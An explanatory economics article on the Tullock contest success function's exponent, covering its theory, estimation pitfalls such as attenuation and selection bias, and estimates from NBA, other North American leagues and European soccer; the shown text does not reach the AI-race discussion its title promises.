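# How decisive is spending in contests? Estimates from sports, elections, litigation, war and R&D, and their bearing on AI races

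## What the exponent in a contest measures

In economics, a contest is a rivalry in which each side spends resources it cannot get back, to raise its chance of winning a prize. Examples include wars, lawsuits, election campaigns, sports seasons and patent races. The side that spends more usually has the better chance, but upsets are far more common in some kinds of contest than in others. Economists describe that difference with an exponent, which measures how strongly the odds of winning respond to the ratio of the two sides' spending. Researchers have estimated it from the records of several kinds of contest. The competition to develop advanced AI has no such record yet, so any estimate for it has to start from those other contests.

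Take two rivals, one of which spends twice as much as the other. How likely is the bigger spender to win? If a coin toss settles the matter, the answer is 50%. If a judge simply counts the money, it is 100%. Anything in between needs a rule that turns the two amounts into a probability, which economists call a contest success function. The most common one is

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

Here x and y are what the first and second sides spend, and p is the first side's probability of winning. The power r is the Tullock exponent. A side that spends twice as much as the other wins two times in three if r is 1, and four times in five if r is 2.

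### Reading the number

The meaning of r is clearest in terms of odds, the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. When one side's probability is divided by the other's, the denominators cancel and leave

p / (1 − p) = (x / y)^r

Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line:

ln(odds) = r · ln(x / y)

So r is the elasticity of the odds. If one side raises its spending by 1% relative to the other, its odds of winning go up by about r%. This relationship lets statisticians estimate r with a logit regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. To judge the size of an effect, it helps to convert odds to probabilities. In an even contest, spending 10% more raises a side's probability of winning from 50% to 50.5% if r is 0.2, to 52.4% if r is 1, and to 58.3% if r is 3.5.

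The table shows the formula's results for larger spending gaps. Its last column gives the spending advantage a side would need to win nine times out of ten.

| r | Chance of winning at 2:1 | Chance of winning at 10:1 | Spending ratio needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53% | 61% | about 59,000:1 |
| 0.7 | 62% | 83% | 23:1 |
| 1 | 67% | 91% | 9:1 |
| 1.5 | 74% | 97% | 4.3:1 |
| 3.5 | 92% | 99.97% | 1.9:1 |

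At r = 0 spending has no effect and the contest is pure luck. At r = 1 it is a lottery in which each dollar buys one ticket, rivals can buy as many tickets as they like, and one ticket is drawn. Gordon Tullock, the economist who gave the exponent its name, used this comparison in a paper collected in *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005). In the limit, as r grows very large, the top spender always wins, however small the lead. Economists call this limit an all-pay auction because the highest bidder wins and the losers still pay their bids.

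A particular value of r might arise if each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random shock, and the better performance wins. In *Contest functions*, a survey of the theory, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) explain that the formula above follows exactly if the shocks have a certain bell-like distribution with a long upper tail. The exponent then measures how tightly the shocks cluster. When r is low, luck outweighs most differences in effort, but as r rises the shocks vary less, until luck rarely overturns a lead.

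"Effort" in that sentence is not quite the same as money. Jia and colleagues point out that a sports team's or an army's effort depends on many inputs, which money buys with varying efficiency. Suppose that doubling a budget raises effective effort by only about 40%. A contest with an exponent of 2 in effort will then have an exponent of about 1 in dollars. Any value of r therefore applies only to the input that was measured.

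The formula extends easily to more than two rivals. Each one's probability of winning is its own spending raised to the power r, divided by the sum of the same quantity over everybody:

p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r)

The exponent matters even more in a crowded field. A leader facing ten rivals who each spend half as much wins 17% of the time if r is 1, and 53% of the time if r is 3.5. This calculation assumes, however, that the odds between any two rivals do not depend on who else is competing. A third candidate who takes votes mainly from one of the other two would violate this assumption, and Jia and colleagues cite empirical evidence that it fails in many real contests.

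### Where the formula and the word "decisiveness" come from

Tullock published the formula in 1980, in an essay reprinted as *Efficient Rent Seeking* (2008). Rent-seeking is spending to win a privilege from a government, such as a monopoly or a tariff. Tullock wanted to know how much of a privilege's value competitors would spend trying to win it, which depends on how effectively spending raises their chances. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, note that the formula had become standard in research on rent-seeking and in other fields, and that theorists had studied the case r = 1 the most.

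The economist Jack Hirshleifer extended the idea to armed conflict, strikes, lawsuits and elections. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989), he wrote the rule in its odds form and called the exponent the "mass effect parameter". He wrote in *The Technology of Conflict as an Economic Activity* (1991), as quoted in Hwang's *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (2009), that the parameter scales "the decisiveness of fighting effort disparities". By the time of *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000), he was calling it the decisiveness parameter. Other authors call it a noise, sensitivity or discrimination parameter and write it with half a dozen letters, but they all mean the exponent r in the ratio formula.

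### Ratios or differences

The Tullock formula looks only at the ratio of the two sides' resources. Hirshleifer's 1989 paper set a second family beside it, in which the gap between them decides the outcome:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(k · (y − x)))

The constant k plays the same role in the difference form as r does in the ratio form. The two forms look similar but can give very different probabilities, as an example from Hwang shows. Suppose that two fighters face one, and the pair wins with probability p. The difference form gives a force of 1,001 the same probability of beating a force of 1,000, while the ratio form gives that probability to a force of 2,000 against 1,000.

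In the ratio form, the chance of winning depends only on the ratio between the two sides. If r is 1, two fighters beat one 67% of the time and 2,000 beat 1,000 equally often, but 1,001 beat 1,000 only 50.02% of the time. The difference form uses the gap between the sides instead. If k is set so that two fighters again beat one 67% of the time, 1,001 also beat 1,000 67% of the time, and 2,000 are practically certain to beat 1,000. Hwang sees problems with both forms. One extra fighter should count for less in a big army than in a skirmish, which counts against the difference form, but a two-to-one advantage may well be worth more to thousands than to a pair, which the ratio form rules out. Hwang proposes a more general function with one additional parameter, which has the two forms as its limiting cases.

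One of Hirshleifer's two complaints about the ratio form was that a side that spends nothing loses for certain to an opponent who spends a single dollar. Peace can therefore never be stable, because if both sides spend nothing and split the prize, either can raise its share from 50% to 100% by spending almost nothing. Under the difference form, a side that does not resist keeps some chance of winning, or some share of the prize, which is closer to what happens when a country surrenders. Hirshleifer suggested that the ratio form suits something like an open battlefield with full information, while the difference form suits places with refuges, poor information and victors who get tired.

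The second complaint is about where extra resources do the most good. Hirshleifer argued that, in military experience, the great gain comes in going from slightly weaker than the enemy to slightly stronger. The economist Christian Ewerhart likewise says returns should rise until a side has drawn level and fall after that. The difference form behaves this way. In the ratio form, returns diminish from the first dollar if r is 1 or less. If r is higher, they rise at first but start to fall before the side reaches parity. At r = 3.5, for instance, they start to fall when a side spends about 85% as much as its rival.

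These are fair objections, and they bite hardest at the extremes, where one side spends nothing or has almost nothing. For comparing one field with another, however, the ratio form has an advantage that is hard to give up. Its exponent has no units. Doubling both budgets, or converting them from dollars to euros, leaves r and all the probabilities unchanged, so it makes sense to set an r from baseball beside an r from a battlefield. The k of the difference form is so much per soldier or so much per dollar, and there is no obvious way to compare the two. (Theorists have tended to prefer the ratio form for a less lofty reason. In many of their models the difference form leaves the rivals with no stable pair of spending levels to settle on.)

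### Advantages that spending did not buy

Equal spending does not always mean an equal chance. A team plays at home, an incumbent is already known to the voters, or one party to a lawsuit happens to be telling the truth. The usual way to allow for this is to give one side's effort a weight, a:

p = a · x^r / (a · x^r + y^r)

In logarithms the weight becomes a separate term:

ln(odds) = ln(a) + r · ln(x / y)

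The first term is the height of the line, and the second contains its slope, r. If a is 1.5, the favored side wins 60% of the time when spending is equal, whatever the value of r. How lopsided a contest is at equal spending therefore doesn't determine how strongly it responds to money.

The spending needed to restore even odds depends on both the advantage a and the exponent r, because the other side must outspend the favored side by a factor of a^(1/r). Against an advantage of 1.5, that means spending 12% more if r is 3.5, 50% more if r is 1, and more than seven times as much if r is 0.2. When r is low, even a modest advantage of this kind can be too large for any realistic budget to offset. Such an advantage can also mislead anyone trying to measure r, because if it attracts money, as incumbency does, its effect is easy to mistake for an effect of the money.

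Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, derives a general formula in which each rival's strength is b + a · x^r, where b is the rival's head start, the strength it has before spending anything. A rival with a positive b has some chance of winning even if it spends nothing, which answers Hirshleifer's first complaint while keeping the exponent. But r no longer equals the elasticity of the odds. When spending is small relative to the head start, the odds respond to it less than r would suggest.

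### What depends on it in a race

The exponent r determines how much extra spending changes a side's chance of winning. If that chance is p, raising the side's spending by 1% adds roughly r · p · (1 − p) percentage points to it. When r is 3.5, the gain is almost 0.9 of a point if the rivals spend equally, and about a thousandth of a point if one outspends the other ten to one. When r is 0.7, the corresponding gains are 0.18 and 0.10 of a point. A high exponent makes extra spending very valuable in a close race and nearly useless to both sides in a lopsided one. With a low exponent, extra spending has only a small effect in a close race, but that effect shrinks much less as the gap widens.

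A leader's safety depends just as heavily on r. A leader with twice the budget of its only rival loses 47% of the time if r is 0.2 and 8% if r is 3.5. Over a longer period, the winnings from one round can pay for the next, and Hirshleifer argued in 2000 that one side is then likely to end up dominant unless decisiveness is fairly low. But Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, observed that the poorer side often has reason to put a larger share of its resources into the fight, and so tends to catch up. In that model, the richer side pulls further ahead only when decisiveness is high enough.

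The exponent also affects how much rivals spend. Baye and colleagues show that when two evenly matched rivals both value the prize at Q and r is no more than 2, each spends r · Q / 4 in equilibrium. That is 5% of the prize each if r is 0.2 and 25% if r is 1. If r is above 2, the formula would have them together spend more than the prize is worth, which neither would accept, so they randomize their bids instead. If they can bid any amount, their combined spending on average equals the value of the prize. Laboratory subjects also spend more when r is higher. In an experiment by Millner and Pratt that Baye and colleagues discuss, people competing for $8 spent an average of $2.24 each when r was 1 and $3.34 each when it was 3.

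The experimenters in that laboratory chose r, and theorists usually assume a value for it too, often 1. Jia and colleagues note that many theorists keep r at or below 1 to make sure that their models have a simple equilibrium. That choice is not evidence about how wars or elections work. Few people have tried to measure r. In 2009, Hwang called empirical studies rare and named two, one on basketball and one on English soccer. Four years later, Jia and colleagues still found only a small body of empirical work, compared with a rich theoretical literature.

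## How the exponent is estimated, and what biases it

Most estimates of r come from records of what each side spent in past contests and who won. Without such records, an economist can try to infer r from how much rivals chose to spend, because people should spend more where spending works better. Either method can produce a badly wrong estimate, though the direction of the error is often predictable.

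### Regression on wins and losses

The odds form of the Tullock formula, ln(odds) = ln(a) + r · ln(x / y), is a straight line with slope r. If one side spent twice as much as the other in each of a thousand contests, and the bigger spender won 620 of them, the odds would be 620 to 380, or 1.63, and r would be ln(1.63) / ln(2), or about 0.7. Spending ratios vary in real contests, so researchers fit the line with a logit regression, which finds the values of a and r that make the recorded wins and losses most probable.

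The precision of the estimate depends on how unequal the spending is. Suppose that r is 1 and the sides differ only in spending. If one side always spends twice as much as the other, it takes about 940 contests to reduce the standard error to 0.1, at which point the true value probably lies within 0.2 of the estimate. If one side always spends only 20% more, it takes about 12,000 contests. Years of results from a league of evenly funded teams can therefore give only a rough estimate of r.

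The regression also fails if the bigger spender won every contest in the data, because the fit then keeps improving as r rises and no value is best. The mathematician L. R. Ford described a similar problem in 1957 for studies that estimate a separate strength for each competitor. Jia and colleagues explain that these studies have a best estimate only if, for every way of dividing the competitors into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. Otherwise the fit keeps improving as one group's strengths rise.

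Jia and colleagues add some standards from the economist Uwe Sunde, who worked with tennis results. The contestants should be individuals, because teammates may coordinate badly or leave the work to each other. There should be only two, so that nobody can form an alliance. Both should know the prize and the opponent in advance, and no longer-term benefits should affect how hard they try. Tennis comes fairly close to meeting these standards, but wars, elections and patent races mostly don't, and Jia and colleagues concede that many data sets violate them.

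*An Empirical Study of Contest Success Functions* (Jia 2006), for example, estimates the exponent, r, from 29,066 National Basketball Association (NBA) games played between the 1991–92 and 2003–04 seasons. Because nobody can observe effort directly, Jia used "salary-on-court", which multiplies each player's pay per minute by the minutes he played in that game and adds up the results for the team. The regression included a separate constant for each team, to account for strengths that salary does not capture, and a single r for the whole league. The estimate of r was 1.27, with a standard error of about 0.03. At that value, a team with twice its opponent's salary on court wins about 71% of the time if their constants are equal.

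The constants ranged widely, from 0.62 for the Memphis Grizzlies to 2.18 for the Utah Jazz. With the same salary on court, Utah would beat Memphis 78% of the time.

### Inferring r from what rivals spend

Suppose that n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V to each of them. A rival should keep adding money until the last dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar. When they all spend the same amount x, an extra dollar raises one rival's probability of winning by r(n − 1) / (n²x). Multiplying that by V, setting the result equal to 1 and solving for x gives

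x = r(n − 1)V / n²

which an economist who knows x and V can turn around:

r = n²x / ((n − 1)V)

If two rivals each spend 20% of the prize, r is 4 × 0.2, or 0.8. This method needs no data on wins or losses, so it would work even for a contest that nobody has won yet.

However, average spending can identify r only up to a limit. Together, n rivals spend a share r(n − 1) / n of the prize's value, which reaches 100% when r is 2 for two rivals and 1.33 for four. Increasing r beyond that point doesn't change average spending. The economist also has to know what the prize is worth to the rivals, and assuming twice the true value halves the estimate of r.

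The bigger problem is that people do not spend what the theory predicts. Laboratory experiments can test this because the experimenter sets r. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 experiments with the lottery rule, where r is 1. In 28 of them, subjects spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount, and the median excess was 72%. An economist who estimated r from spending alone would get 1.72 at the median excess. The excess in those 28 experiments ranged from 10% to 256%, so the estimates could range from 1.1 to about 3.6, even though the true r was always 1.

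This excess is harder to correct for than a constant one would be, because it varies with things that have nothing to do with r. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues that Sheremeta discusses, people overspent by 30% against one opponent, 61% against three and 230% against eight. The formula would turn those figures into exponents of 1.3, 1.6 and 3.3. Spending also varies with how much money the subjects have. In one of Sheremeta's own experiments, four players competed for a prize of 120, and the equilibrium was to spend 22.5 each. Players with 60 to spend averaged 29.3, while players with 40 averaged 21.0, so the formula would give an r of 1.30 for the first group and 0.93 for the second.

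Part of the explanation is error, since a confused person who picks a number at random will tend to pick a higher one if the budget is larger. But people also seem to like winning. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, more than 40% of subjects still paid for a chance to win it. Winning is worth more to them than the prize's cash value, so an estimate of r based on the cash value will be too high.

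Estimating r from spending can also give too low a value. When r was 3 in the Millner and Pratt experiment, the subjects' spending implied a value of only 1.67. But Sheremeta (2018) found in *Experimental Research on Contests* that most of the theory's comparative predictions hold in the laboratory, including that people spend more when the prize is bigger and less when luck counts for more. Spending might therefore show which of two similar contests is more decisive, even though it is a poor guide to the value of r in either.

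### Letting the data draw the curve

Both of these methods assume that the Tullock formula is right. *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Contests with Uncertainty* (Shakhgildyan, 2023) shows how to estimate the chance of winning without that assumption. In its model, each side's impact is its spending times a random factor, which stands for reputation, luck and everything else that money did not buy. The side with the larger impact wins, so the first side wins whenever the spending ratio x / y is greater than the ratio of the other side's random factor to its own. To estimate the first side's chance of winning at a spending ratio of 2, the researcher takes the contests with ratios near 2, weights the nearest ones most heavily, and calculates the share that the first side won. Repeating this at other ratios shows how the chance of winning changes with the spending ratio, without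 assuming a shape for the curve.

Shakhgildyan applied the method to 6,562 elections for the US House of Representatives between 1972 and 2016, each with an incumbent and a challenger. The incumbent's estimated chance of winning was 85% when the two spent the same amount, 88% when the incumbent spent twice as much as the challenger, and 94% when the incumbent spent four times as much. Converted to odds, these estimates imply an exponent of roughly 0.4 between equal spending and 2:1, and 1.1 between 2:1 and 4:1. Under the Tullock formula, the two exponents would be the same. The difference may be real, but it may also come from the smoothing or from small errors in the estimated probabilities, since one percentage point changes the odds a lot when the probabilities are this high.

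A flexible curve doesn't correct for the reasons candidates spend what they spend, though. Shakhgildyan assumes that the random factors are independent of spending. If donors give more to challengers whose opponents are in trouble, that assumption fails, and the curve no longer shows the effect of changing budgets. Shakhgildyan's prediction that equal spending would cut the incumbents' winning rate from 94% to 85% depends on this assumption.

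Models of this kind usually also assume that the rivals are playing an equilibrium, which lets the researcher infer each rival's costs or how much it values winning. *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops a test of that assumption for a class of games that includes Tullock contests. The test involves calculating how much a player must value the prize for its spending to make sense. In equilibrium the inferred value should rise with spending, so if it falls anywhere, something in the model is wrong. When the researchers applied the test to bids for asphalt paving contracts, they found evidence against equilibrium play in markets where earlier work had detected collusion, and none in a market where earlier work had not. The test can't be used to estimate r, because the researcher has to specify the contest success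 function in advance, but it could flag data for which the spending formula would be misleading.

### Noisy measures of effort

Salaries, troop numbers and campaign budgets are proxies for effort, which can't be observed directly. Random error in a proxy biases the estimate of r towards zero, an effect called attenuation. Many of the contests that look most lopsided in the data look that way partly because of error, and the two sides were actually closer to even. The apparent favorite therefore wins less often than it would if its recorded advantage were accurate, which makes the estimated slope too flat.

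When the proxy for effort is noisy, the estimated r is roughly the true r multiplied by the proxy's reliability, which is the share of the variation in the recorded log ratio that reflects real differences in effort. With a reliability of 50%, a true r of 1.5 would be estimated at about 0.75.

Jia's NBA data show some sources of such errors. Teams often sign players years in advance, so a salary may reflect how good a player used to be. Where the source had no salary for a player, it filled in the league minimum. Jia also checked salaries against four playing statistics, which together explained 46% of the variation, and only points per game had a significant positive effect. Judged by these errors alone, 1.27 is probably too low as an estimate of how much effort matters, though it may be more accurate as an estimate of how much salary matters.

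If the reliability is known from another source, the researcher can divide the estimate by it. Otherwise the usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that is correlated with effort and connected to the outcome only through effort. A second proxy for effort can serve as the instrument if its errors are unrelated to those in the first. Economists who study civil wars have used rainfall, which affects harvests and incomes. Rainfall is a valid instrument only if it has no other effect on the fighting, but it might have one, for example by making the ground muddy.

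### Strengths that the regression leaves out

Sides with bigger budgets often have other advantages. Suppose that r is 1, but sides that spend twice as much as their opponents also tend to be better known, which doubles their odds again. They win four times in five, and a regression that leaves out fame will give an r of 2. This bias is likely wherever success attracts money, as when donors back the expected winner.

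The weaker side can also spend more to make up for its disadvantage, which biases the estimate of r downward. Suppose r is 1 and the weaker side's odds would be 1 to 2 at equal spending. If it spends twice as much as its opponent, the two win equally often, and spending then appears to have no effect. If the weaker side overcompensates, the estimate can turn negative. When both sides double their budgets because a contest looks close, the ratio between them stays the same, so the estimate is biased only if one side responds more than the other.

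Even a strength unrelated to spending affects the estimate of r. Suppose that r is 1 and that one side in each contest has a fourfold advantage in such a strength. The bigger spender has this advantage in half of the contests, and the smaller spender has it in the rest. When spending is 2:1, the bigger spender wins 89% of the time with the advantage and 33% of the time against it. The average is 61%, which gives an estimated r of 0.65. That estimate correctly describes the bigger spender's chances when nothing else is known about the rivals, but it understates how much the odds in any particular contest respond to spending.

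Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, compare the problem to an old one in production economics. Managers base hiring partly on things the statistician cannot see, so output and hiring move together for reasons unrelated to what an extra worker would produce. Generals and campaign managers choose their resources in the same way.

One remedy is to measure the missing strengths or, as in Jia's study, give each competitor a constant that absorbs them. But a constant can only absorb strengths that don't change over time. The Chicago Bulls have the same constant for 1998, when they won the championship, and for the next season, when their average salary on court fell by 72%. A stronger remedy is to use natural experiments, which are events that change one side's resources for reasons unrelated to its chances, such as an injury to a star player or a court decision about spending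 limits. These events are rare, and they reveal the effect of money only in the contests they affected.

### Spending that reacts to the score

In a long contest, how the contest is going can affect how much each side spends. A basketball coach with a big lead in the fourth quarter rests his best players, and a general whose army is losing badly may stop sending reinforcements. These cutbacks lower the side's recorded effort, which makes the estimate of r too low when the winner relaxes and too high when the loser gives up.

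In a later, 2008 version of the NBA study, Jia dealt with this by removing games. According to Jia and colleagues, he dropped every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because the coaches might already have sent in their substitutes. He also dropped each team's last ten or so regular-season games, those played after March 31, because by then some teams had secured first place in their division and others had no hope of reaching the playoffs.

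Selecting games by date is safer than excluding those with a 20-point lead, because the date does not depend on how a game went. A 20-point lead partly reflects better players on court, so excluding those games removes some of the stronger side's clearest victories and could push r down. The estimate of 1.27 comes from the 2006 version, which used all the games.

Hindsight can also bias measurements made after the event. Military historians who scored the morale and leadership of armies in past battles knew who had won, and may have given the winners better marks. Jia and Skaperdas cite evidence that this bias was not severe in the main collection of battle data, where few of those scores were strongly related to victory. Hindsight is less likely to distort counts of soldiers than scores for morale.

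### Contests that never happen

Most rivalries never reach an open contest. Weak candidates decide not to run, small countries give in, and the parties to a lawsuit usually settle when both can see who would win. The contests that do take place are therefore unrepresentative. A side that chooses to fight a much richer rival probably knows of some strength that does not appear in the budget. Such sides win more often than an average underdog would, so money looks less decisive than it is.

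This selection usually makes the estimate of r too low, but not always. An overconfident underdog, for example, might choose to fight and lose even more often than expected from its budget. Selection also removes many of the lopsided contests that would have been most informative. Statisticians can model the decision to compete, but they need a variable that influences that decision and not the result. It is simpler to find contests that the participants cannot avoid. A sports league fixes its schedule in advance and every team has to play, which is a large part of why economists trust sports data.

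### Ratio, logit or probit

Economists often call the difference form of the contest success function the "logit form", but a logit regression can estimate either the ratio form or the difference form. It estimates the ratio form if its input is the log of the spending ratio, and the difference form if its input is the gap in spending. The probit form also uses the gap, but assumes that luck is normally distributed.

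Researchers have found it hard to tell from data which form is right. Jia and colleagues describe a long dispute in psychology, which uses the same formulas to model how people choose between two options. In 1965 Burke and Zinnes found that probit fitted three data sets considerably better than logit, but a year later Hohle found that logit fitted all six of his better. A later survey concluded that a convincing test would need an unrealistic amount of data. The statistician Hal Stern compared such models on the 1986 National League baseball season and found hardly any difference between them.

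Jia compared models on the NBA data using Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data support one model over another. A Bayes factor is the probability of the observed results under one model divided by their probability under the other, with each probability averaged over the plausible values of that model's parameters. Jia and Skaperdas report that the probit form had the strongest support. But in Jia's 2006 models, the ratio form had a single slope for the whole league, while the logit and probit forms gave each team its own slope and home advantage, which may explain some of the probit form's better fit. Peeters (2011), in *The shape of success*, compared the ratio and difference forms across the four major American sports leagues and found that the ratio form fitted better. Hwang reached the same conclusion about seventeenth-century European battles.

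For moderate spending advantages, the assumed distribution of luck makes little difference. A version of the ratio form that uses the normal curve, matched to an r of 1 near even spending, gives the bigger spender a 93% chance of winning at 10:1, while the Tullock formula gives 91%. But at 100:1, the smaller side wins about one time in 100 under the Tullock formula and one time in 500 under the normal curve. Hardly any data set has enough contests that lopsided to show which formula fits better, so predictions about very unequal rivals depend heavily on the choice of formula.

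### Games, series and the unit of contest

Many large contests consist of smaller ones. A basketball championship is a series of up to seven games, a war is made up of battles, and a party wins control of a legislature by winning a majority of its seats. Luck tends to even out over many rounds, so the large contest is more decisive than the small ones.

The effect is easy to calculate for a best-of-n series, where n is odd and the side that wins most of the games takes the prize. (It makes no difference whether they play the remaining games once one side has a majority.) Winning a particular game changes the result only if the other n − 1 games split evenly. Between equal sides, the probability of that is C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2^(n − 1), where C counts the ways to choose which of the other games one side wins. A small increase in a side's chance of winning each game helps in all n of them,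 so its chance of winning the series rises by

n · C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2^(n − 1)

times as much. Near even odds, log odds and probabilities move in proportion, which means that r grows by the same factor. For best of seven it is 7 × 20 / 64, or 2.19. Jia's estimate of 1.27 for a single game would become about 2.8 for a playoff series.

| Games in the series | Multiplier for r near parity | Chance of winning the series at 2:1, if r is 1 per game |
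|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 74% |
| 5 | 1.88 | 79% |
| 7 | 2.19 | 83% |
| 101 | 8.04 | over 99.9% |

The multiplier is about 0.8√n and increases somewhat as the sides become less equal. If r is 1 for each game, a best-of-seven series behaves as if r were 2.25 at 2:1 and 2.7 at 10:1.

The formula assumes that the spending ratio stays constant and that luck in one game is independent of luck in the next. A series is no more decisive than a single game if the same piece of luck, such as an injury before the first game, decides every game, or if the loser of the first game gives up. Sheremeta reports something similar in laboratory races, where effort declines as one player gets further ahead. The formula's multiplier is therefore closer to an upper limit for most real contests between fairly equal sides.

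Even so, the multiplier is large enough that two estimates are comparable only if they refer to the same unit of contest, or if one has been converted to the other's unit. An exponent of 1 for battles and an exponent of 2 for wars might describe the same kind of fighting. An exponent of 0.2 for a single legislative seat looks like almost pure luck, but it could become 1.6 for control of a chamber with 101 seats.

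The unit of contest that an exponent applies to is not always obvious from the data. A researcher might regress the share of games each team won in a season on its payroll. Each observation covers a season, but the exponent applies to a single game, because a team's share of wins estimates its chance of winning each game. The exponent would usually be larger if the researcher used the same payrolls to explain who won the championship.

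## Team sports: payroll and winning

Professional sports leagues supply some of the best data for estimating r because they play thousands of games with clear results on a fixed schedule, and team payrolls are fairly easy to find. In *Fundamentals and Institutional Choice in US Sports Leagues*, Gonzalez-Eiras, Harmon and Rossi (2020) estimated the exponent in the same way for the four biggest North American leagues: the NBA, the National Football League (NFL), the National Hockey League (NHL) and Major League Baseball (MLB). Using 19,538 regular-season games from four seasons between 2011 and 2015, they ran a logit regression of home wins on the log of the two teams' payroll ratio, with a separate slope for each league.

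| League | r | Standard error | Chance of winning one game at 2:1 | Typical payroll advantage | Chance of winning with that advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 1.54 | 0.36 | 74% | 29% | 60% |
| NFL | 0.98 | 0.46 | 66% | 20% | 54% |
| NHL | 0.74 | 0.20 | 63% | 21% | 54% |
| MLB | 0.16 | 0.06 | 53% | 74% | 52% |

The 2:1 column compares the leagues at the same payroll ratio, but gaps that wide are rare outside baseball. In these four seasons no NHL team had twice its opponent's payroll, and the widest gap in the NFL was 2.05 to 1. The last two columns therefore use one standard deviation of each league's own log payroll ratios. Baseball has by far the most unequal payrolls, but payroll has the least effect on winning there. In the game with the widest gap, one team had 8.7 times the other's payroll, and an r of 0.16 gives the richer team only a 59% chance of winning.

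The gap between basketball and baseball is far too large to be due to chance. The NFL's position is much less certain because its teams play only 16 games each and have similar payrolls. Its true exponent could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.9. Gonzalez-Eiras and colleagues calculate that they would need more than twice as many seasons to rule out that football has the highest exponent of the four. The NBA figure is consistent with the 1.27 that Jia estimated from an earlier period and a different measure of pay.

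Including a constant for home advantage in the regression barely changes the exponents, because rich teams play at home no more often than poor ones. With equal payrolls, the home team wins about 59% of the time in the NBA and 54% in MLB. To cancel that advantage, a visiting team would need a payroll 26% larger than its host's in the NBA, but 2.4 times as large in MLB, even though home advantage is smaller in baseball.

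### Why a dollar buys more wins in basketball

Gonzalez-Eiras and colleagues attribute the differences to each sport's rules, which determine, for example, how often each team gets to attack and how much luck there is in scoring.

More attacks in a game, like more games in a playoff series, make the better team more likely to win. A basketball team has the ball more than 90 times in a game, so a team that is slightly better on each possession usually wins. A hockey game typically has five or six goals in total, so one deflected puck can decide it.

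The number of players also affects how much one star can contribute. A basketball team has only five players on court at once, and a star can play most of the game and take a large share of the shots. In baseball, even the best hitter has to wait for eight teammates to bat before his next turn. The best starting pitcher usually plays in only one game in five, but his salary counts towards the payroll for all five.

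This explanation is plausible, but four leagues are too few to separate the effect of scoring from the effect of team size. Gonzalez-Eiras and colleagues did not try to do so, because they were studying why some leagues restrict spending more than others. Their theory is that a high exponent gives each team a strong reason to outbid the rest, and since one team's win is another's loss, much of that spending cancels out. Owners in such a league therefore gain more from rules that hold spending down, such as revenue sharing or payroll caps. Among the NBA, NHL and MLB, regulation is strictest where the exponent is highest, as the theory predicts. The NFL has the strictest rules of the four leagues but only the second-highest estimate, though its standard error is large enough for the result to be consistent with the theory.

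### How well payroll measures talent

Payroll is a proxy for talent, and in the NFL it has to be corrected for quarterback injuries. A starting quarterback earns a very large part of a team's payroll and is often injured, and when he is out, the season's payroll greatly overstates the talent on the field. Gonzalez-Eiras and colleagues therefore checked who started each game and subtracted the regular quarterback's salary whenever he was injured. Without that correction, the NFL exponent is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which might wrongly suggest that money does not matter in football.

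A second estimate for the NFL supports the corrected one. Gregory-Smith (2021), in *Wages and labor productivity*, ran a similar regression on the 2011 to 2015 seasons that accounted for injured players' wages, home advantage and the teams' recent records. The coefficient on the log wage bill relative to the opponent's was 1.27 (standard error about 0.44).

Payroll can also greatly understate the quality of a team with several good young players, and this error is harder to correct. The estimates of r assume that all teams in a league pay the same price for the same talent, but young players often earn less than equally good veterans. A player who enters the NFL from college cannot move to another team during his first contract, which typically lasts four years. Gregory-Smith found that players on these contracts earned about 46% less than veterans with the same performance record. Baseball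 players usually need six years in the major leagues before they can offer themselves to every team.

Some of this error is random and pulls the estimate of r towards zero. Some is systematic, because American leagues generally give losing teams first pick of new players, who are the cheapest talent. Those teams may have cut their payrolls because they lost. The systematic error also makes payroll look less decisive than talent is.

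Errors in payroll as a measure of talent probably don't fully explain baseball's low exponent. If the true r in baseball were as high as the NHL's estimate of 0.74, payroll would have a reliability of only about 22%, meaning that more than three-quarters of the variation in payroll ratios had nothing to do with talent. Payroll is a rough measure, but probably not that rough, and the NHL estimate has errors of its own. Errors of a given size also make up a smaller share of payroll differences in baseball than in football and hockey, where salary caps keep payrolls close together.

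### European soccer

About a quarter of soccer matches end in a draw, so the basic Tullock formula needs an extension. Yildizparlak (2018), in *An Application of Contest Success Functions for Draws on European Soccer*, compared several extensions using 10,569 matches from seven national leagues. Instead of payroll, the measure of talent was the average market value of the players who started each match, as estimated by the website Transfermarkt. One of the two best-fitting formulas was

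p(home win) = (a · x^s / (a · x^s + y^s))^k

p(away win) = (y^s / (a · x^s + y^s))^k

Here x and y are the home and away teams' values, a is home advantage, and k is a number greater than 1. The two probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance of a draw, which rises with k.

The exponent s is not directly comparable with r in the American leagues. Dividing the first line by the second gives the odds of a win against a loss:

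p(home win) / p(away win) = a^k · (x / y)^(s·k)

r corresponds to s times k. For the English Premier League, s is 0.708 and k is 1.494, which makes r about 1.06. The other good formula, which handles draws differently, gives almost the same answer for evenly matched English teams.

| League | s | r (s · k) | Home elasticity | Away elasticity | Win at 2:1 | Loss at 2:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
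| England | 0.71 | 1.06 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 49% | 24% |
| Germany | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 47% | 25% |
| Turkey | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 47% | 26% |
| Italy | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 45% | 25% |
| Spain | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 46% | 29% |
| Russia | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 43% | 28% |
| France | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 41% | 27% |

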